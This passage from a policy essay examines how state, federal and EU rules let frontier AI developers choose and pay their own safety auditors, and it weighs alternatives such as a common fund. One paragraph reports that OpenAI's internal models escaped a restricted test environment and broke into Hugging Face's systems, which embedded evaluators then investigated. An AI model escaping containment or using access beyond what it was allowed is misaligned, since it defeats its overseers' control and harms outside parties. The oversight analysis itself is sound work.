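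Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and its emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets or security, for example, and must describe and justify them as far as it safely can. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. In an ordinary year, the developer may therefore be the only reader of the full report. Legislators apparently expected the state to obtain some unredacted reports anyway, because they exempted any that it holds from freedom of information requests.

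The audit provisions don't stop a developer from changing auditors every year, or from ending an audit before the auditor delivers her report. The developer has to publish a report once it receives one, so if it expects a bad report, it gains by ending the audit early.

A developer could also compare auditors before the mandate begins. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial audit to find and fix problems. This is sensible and might make the models safer, but a company that commissioned private trials from three firms would also learn which was the most lenient, much as bond issuers could get private indications of a rating before choosing an agency.

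The developer also largely controls what the auditor checks, because it writes the framework and sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. An honest auditor may have to pass a company that faithfully follows a weak framework, just as a carbon credit verifier may have to approve credits calculated by a generous method. The auditor has slightly more grounds to object than the verifier, since the same part of the Act forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the Act exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, and deciding what was reasonable takes judgement.

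The auditor has to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but AI evaluation has few settled standards and no established body that certifies evaluators. She therefore has a lot of discretion in deciding whether a developer "substantially complied".

A developer that does not have an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the first penalty would be at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. These penalties apply to developers, so an auditor who wrongly passes one would not have to pay them.

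### California regulates the auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405, whose final text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines independence in more detail than the other. It creates a public registry of AI auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

A registered auditor can't audit a company if their relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. The auditor also can't evaluate its own work, so a firm that designed a developer's safety controls couldn't audit them. A similar rule in Brazil might have made TÜV SÜD choose between advising Vale on the dam at Brumadinho and certifying it.

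The law restricts moves from developer to auditor more than moves from auditor to developer. Someone who had a responsible role in the work under audit can't audit it until 12 months after leaving the developer. Earlier versions of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bars them only while they are taking part in it. An auditor could apply for a job at the company as soon as the audit ends, which gives her a reason to please the company during it. This is a realistic worry because METR already has to compete with developers for staff.

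AB 1405 restricts nearly every financial tie between auditors and the companies they audit, but "reasonable compensation" from the audited company does not by itself count as a conflict of interest. Every auditor has this tie under the client-pays model.

Californians will be able to report an auditor's misconduct to a state agency, which can investigate and remove the auditor from the registry. Auditors may not punish employees who report them. These protections depend on someone noticing a problem and complaining, and the law doesn't provide for routine back-checks. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards, and their licensing board investigates complaints against them.

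The auditor gives her report to the audited company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. But she must list material gaps in the evidence or access she was given. This rule is useful because it makes it harder to pass a company without disclosing what it withheld.

The second law, SB 813, creates a category of AI auditors called independent verification organisations, which need recognised expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 2028 to write the criteria for joining. These organisations may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, but the payment must not depend on the result. They must have no "operational or management dependence" on those companies, and must report each year on funding changes that could affect their independence.

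It is unclear whether an organisation that earned most of its income from one developer would meet this test. The law sets only minimum criteria, so the agency could be stricter and, for example, cap the share of income that can come from any one company. The agency could probably do more for independence this way than the legislature has so far.

However, SB 813 expressly doesn't require any company to hire one of these organisations. Some may do so anyway, because an audit is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system. A company that buys an audit for this purpose wants one that will help its defence.

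Illinois thus has few rules for the auditors whose work it requires. California has many, but doesn't require audits under either of these laws. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she saw California's framework as a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. If she is right, California's registry may matter more in a few years.

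Virginia has only ordered a study of whether independent verification organisations would be feasible and useful. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* lists the law as HB 797 and DLA Piper lists it as SB 384, presumably because it passed as matching House and Senate bills. Connecticut has gone slightly further. Its voluntary pilot lets the state approve up to five such organisations.

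### Who wanted these laws

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of California's bill, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The Illinois bill had broadly bipartisan sponsors, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Trump administration strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) thinks the audit requirement may leave Illinois more exposed to a federal challenge than California or New York, though it considers a challenge far from certain.

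A developer might support an audit law because it wants oversight, or because it expects the audits to be easy. Both companies already worked with outside evaluators, so the mandate would also cost them less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. We can't tell from their support alone which reason mattered most.

In California, the advocacy group Fathom sponsored SB 813. Supporters included children's, privacy and AI safety groups, and Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor that also backed AB 1405. TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed SB 813 because it would add to a patchwork of state rules. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it. The version it opposed would have created a seven-member state commission to write safety standards, and the Chamber argued that seven people couldn't know enough about every industry that uses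 AI.

The final version has no commission and instead requires the agency to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The Assembly passed it 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

The Business Software Alliance (2025) opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. So did the Chamber, TechNet and two other trade groups, which argued in a joint letter that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and lacked standards, resources and rules of conduct. Their description was fair, but it also supports passing a law that sets such rules.

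In the letters that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted, supporters and opponents argued about standards, expertise and overlapping rules, but none of them asked whether a developer should be able to choose its own auditor.

### Congress, New York and the European Union

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large frontier AI developers to hire a licensed verification organisation twice a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would license these organisations, set conflict-of-interest rules, review the audit results and suspend organisations that broke the rules. Developers would have to give their auditors unredacted records and access to staff.

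The draft would be stricter than Illinois in one important way: a public body would see the auditors' results and could discipline the auditors. But the developer would still choose its auditor from the licensed organisations. The draft would also protect those organisations from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct, which would remove most of the legal risk of passing a developer carelessly. This protection would cover an auditor whose judgement had unintentionally shifted in her client's favour.

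A second bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER AI Act, followed in July. It would also require checks every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. In October 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* listed one proposal as a discussion draft and the other as introduced, so neither was law. The paper also describes a "voluntary accord" on independent evaluation that leading developers and the Trump administration have endorsed.

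If Congress passes a law, Illinois will accept compliance with it as a substitute only if the federal rules require independent audits at least roughly as demanding as Illinois's own.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but it does not require audits, as the law firm Cooley notes. The October list of enacted and proposed American measures includes no New York proposal for independent verification.

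The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, developers that sign it must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". These evaluators test the model itself, so they can find a danger that the developer's own framework overlooks and that an Illinois auditor checking compliance might never see. But the developer has to arrange the evaluation, so it can normally choose who does it.

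### Voluntary standards and evaluators on site

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a voluntary standard called AEF-1 for outside evaluators' working conditions. A shared standard gives an evaluator some bargaining power, because when she refuses bad terms she can point out that her competitors would refuse them too. This works only if her competitors do refuse, since a developer can still hire someone who ignores the standard.

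*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI assurance levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the developer. Readers could learn from the level how much an audit could have uncovered, which they can't learn from the word "audited". At the higher levels, a developer would find it harder to hide a failed test as Arconic did, but a deep audit doesn't by itself change who hired the auditor.

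Embedded assessment is the most ambitious voluntary proposal. Evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices, with roughly the access of an employee doing similar work. METR first tried this in March 2026, when it tested Anthropic's internal monitoring.

A second attempt, at OpenAI in July and August, showed both how useful such an attempt can be and how much the developer still controls. OpenAI's internal models had escaped from a restricted test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site investigating. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

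In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar commitment. Either company can withdraw its commitment without anyone else's agreement. The paper on embedded assessments cites on-site inspection of banks and nuclear plants as precedents, but regulators send those inspectors, and a bank can't make its inspector leave.

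The paper proposes terms that would limit a developer's power over the findings. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least once a quarter, so the public would notice a missing report and a developer would find it harder to drop an evaluator quietly. The developer could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluator would say whether the redactions affected her conclusions. Serious concerns that the developer left unresolved would go to its board or another oversight body, and in extreme cases to the government.

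Working inside the company could make moral seduction more likely, because an evaluator who has spent a year among its engineers will know them far better than she knows the public. The valuation experiments tested only a few minutes of friendly conversation, so they are weak evidence about the effects of working together for a year. The paper suggests contractual cooling-off periods to protect trade secrets. If these periods kept evaluators from joining the company soon after an audit, they would also weaken one incentive to please it.

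### Should developers pay their own auditors?

Speed is a good argument for letting developers hire their auditors directly. Models change every few months, and a developer can sign a contract as soon as a new one is ready, while a public agency might take longer to appoint an auditor than the developer took to train the model. Expertise is another good argument, because few people can evaluate a frontier model well and the developer probably knows who they are. If an agency chose badly, the audit could be worthless even though it was independent.

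Having the company pay for its audit also puts the cost on the business that creates the risk and profits from it, instead of on taxpayers. Financial auditing is a precedent, since listed companies have long chosen and paid their auditors. That system has had scandals, but investors still rely on it, and the evidence that extra consulting fees make auditors more lenient is mixed.

Critics can accept the argument about cost and still object to developers choosing their own evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* points out that American drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, but the agency decides whether a drug is safe. Evidence from Gujarat also weakens the argument about expertise, because many of the same audit firms reported far more accurately once the factories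 no longer chose them. The argument about speed is harder to answer. An authority could assign each developer an evaluator in advance, for two or three years at a time, so that she was ready when a new model arrived, but she would also have time to grow close to the company.

The precedent of financial auditing supports the critics as much as the defenders. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors' work. The Illinois Act adopts the payment model of financial auditing but does not create a body to inspect auditors' work.

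Critics see credit ratings before 2008 as the closer precedent. Which precedent fits better depends partly on how quickly people discover a bad audit. A dangerous model might cause no visible harm for years, or might cause harm that nobody traces to the audit.

AI developers may also have more reason than most companies to want a mild report. Cooley warns them that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing weak governance, and could serve as evidence in lawsuits. It advises companies to review the role of legal privilege in the audit process. This is ordinary legal advice, but it suggests developers will care about an auditor's wording as much as Kingspan did.

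### A common fund for evaluations

Preventing developers from choosing and paying their own evaluators would probably require a common fund. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes one in which an oversight body would decide which evaluators were qualified. A separate administrator would collect compulsory fees from AI companies, scaled to the size and difficulty of the work, and would choose, assign and pay the evaluators. Neither companies nor evaluators could help govern the administrator.

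Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto that work. The proposal therefore includes versions of the Gujarat reform's main elements.

| | Illinois | California (AB 1405 and SB 813) | Proposed common fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028, if they are large enough | No | Yes, for systems that meet legal criteria for risk |
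| Who picks the auditor? | The developer | The developer | The fund's administrator |
| Who pays the auditor? | The developer | The developer | The fund, from compulsory fees |
| What access does the auditor get? | Everything reasonably necessary | No guarantee, but AB 1405 makes her report gaps | Whatever her approved plan requires, with an arbitrator for disputes |
| Who sees the full report? | The developer; the state and public get a redacted copy | The developer, under AB 1405 | The developer and the oversight body, and a regulator or court if needed |
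| Can the developer drop the auditor? | Yes | Yes | No |

The fund has only partial precedents. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board collects compulsory fees, but it uses them to supervise auditors, whom companies still hire themselves. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is a closer precedent. The US government and the motor industry fund it jointly, and separate committees choose the research and review it. Lead research lacked an arrangement like this when it depended on Ethyl and General Motors.

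A voluntary fund would be much weaker. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions, through a trust that began with $130 million. Meta can't take that money back, but the board depends on the company to add more.

In a policy framework released in June 2026, Anthropic proposed something similar to a common fund. Governments would provide money or arrange pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer. Evaluators would also generally be free to publish their concerns, including about how the developer behaved during the review, as long as they protect confidential information. Both proposals go beyond what Illinois requires.

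In an essay published alongside the framework, Amodei suggested modelling AI regulation on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with compulsory testing by qualified third parties and the power to block a release. The FAA had that power over the 737 MAX but still depended on Boeing's employees.

A fund would have its own problems. With only a handful of qualified evaluators, the administrator might have little choice, and developers could often guess whom it would send. A developer that couldn't dismiss an evaluator could still give her slow or incomplete answers. The proposal would let her report that she had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the developer couldn't pass the audit by withholding answers.

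Evaluators would also depend on the administrator for work, so they would have reason to learn which findings it prefers. This is an improvement if the administrator wants accurate reports, but it might come to want reports that cause no trouble, as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service seems to have done when BRE objected to a report by the service's assessor.
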